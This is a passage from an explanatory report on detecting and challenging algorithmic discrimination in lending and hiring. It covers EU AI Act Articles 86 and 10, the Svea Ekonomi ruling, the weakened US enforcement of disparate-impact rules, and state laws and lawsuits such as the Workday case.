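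A campaign group could collect the explanations and count 80 from group B and 20 from group A. To compare refusal rates, it would also need to know how many people from each group had applied, but it does not have the lender's records of all applicants. If 400 people from group B and 100 from group A had applied, the same counts would mean that the lender had refused 20% of each group. Approved applicants have little reason to request an explanation, and refused applicants who ask may not be typical of the rest.

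An explanation of one decision can be enough to expose direct discrimination. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, which had refused credit to a man with no record of payment problems. The lender's scoring system gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The details of his case also showed the tribunal how the lender treated men and Finnish speakers in general.

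Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Like the GDPR right, this one only lets people learn about their own case, but it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

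### Sensitive data for finding bias

Article 10 of the AI Act is more useful for finding patterns. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. To do this, they may need information that European law normally restricts, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or health.

The article lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data they use, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

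This permission could help a lender that has no record of its applicants' ethnic origin. It does much less for outsiders, because the developer that runs the test can't use the permission to share the sensitive data with a journalist or campaign group, and Article 10 does not require it to publish the results by group.

The act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, including Article 10, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the high-risk classification on which that article depends. The Commission also proposed allowing developers and users of AI systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data to find bias. Even on the original timetable, the two articles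 would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to judge their effects.

### Weaker federal enforcement in the United States

A published disparity can lead to change if someone has the power to act on it. Wright and colleagues say Local Law 144 relies partly on the fear that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, would pursue employers with bad results. That threat has weakened since 2025.

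In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. The EEOC then decided to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The CFPB's 2026 rule applies the same approach to lending.

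The government argues that disparate-impact rules treat unequal outcomes almost as proof of discrimination, even when nobody intended to discriminate. It says that fear of lawsuits pushes employers and lenders to consider race and balance their numbers, and that this undermines merit and violates the constitutional principle of equal treatment.

Critics, including civil rights organisations, reply that a disparity alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. They also argue that intent is very hard to prove, especially when a model has learned a pattern that nobody chose. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), the legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe places discriminatory rules written into code under disparate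 treatment law and patterns learned from skewed data under disparate impact law. The federal retreat therefore affects the kind of discrimination that machine learning is most likely to produce by accident.

The government's argument is somewhat persuasive against repairs that treat groups differently, such as giving group B a higher threshold in the loan model. It is weaker against repairs that do not use race, such as changing what the hospital risk score predicts, or dropping an employment test that disproportionately screens out Black applicants without improving the employer's predictions.

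Suppose a New York employer now publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants. Rejected applicants can still sue under federal law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal it. But the EEOC is less likely to investigate for them, so they may have to pay for lawyers and experts and obtain the employer's records through the courts. Weaker federal enforcement also makes it a little safer for employers to publish bad results and gives them less reason to fix their hiring tools.

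State law can fill part of the gap. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that, under amendments to New York State's discrimination law, an employer can be liable if its AI tool has a discriminatory impact. To avoid liability, the employer needs specific evidence that the tool is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose. An audit with a low ratio could help an applicant begin such a case. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

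Private lawsuits are continuing too. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* describes an age discrimination case against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates. A federal court has provisionally allowed applicants to sue together but has not decided whether Workday discriminated. Suing together could give the applicants access to records that an explanation of a single rejection would not provide. New York's published audits would be little help to them, because the city does not require auditors to compare results by age.
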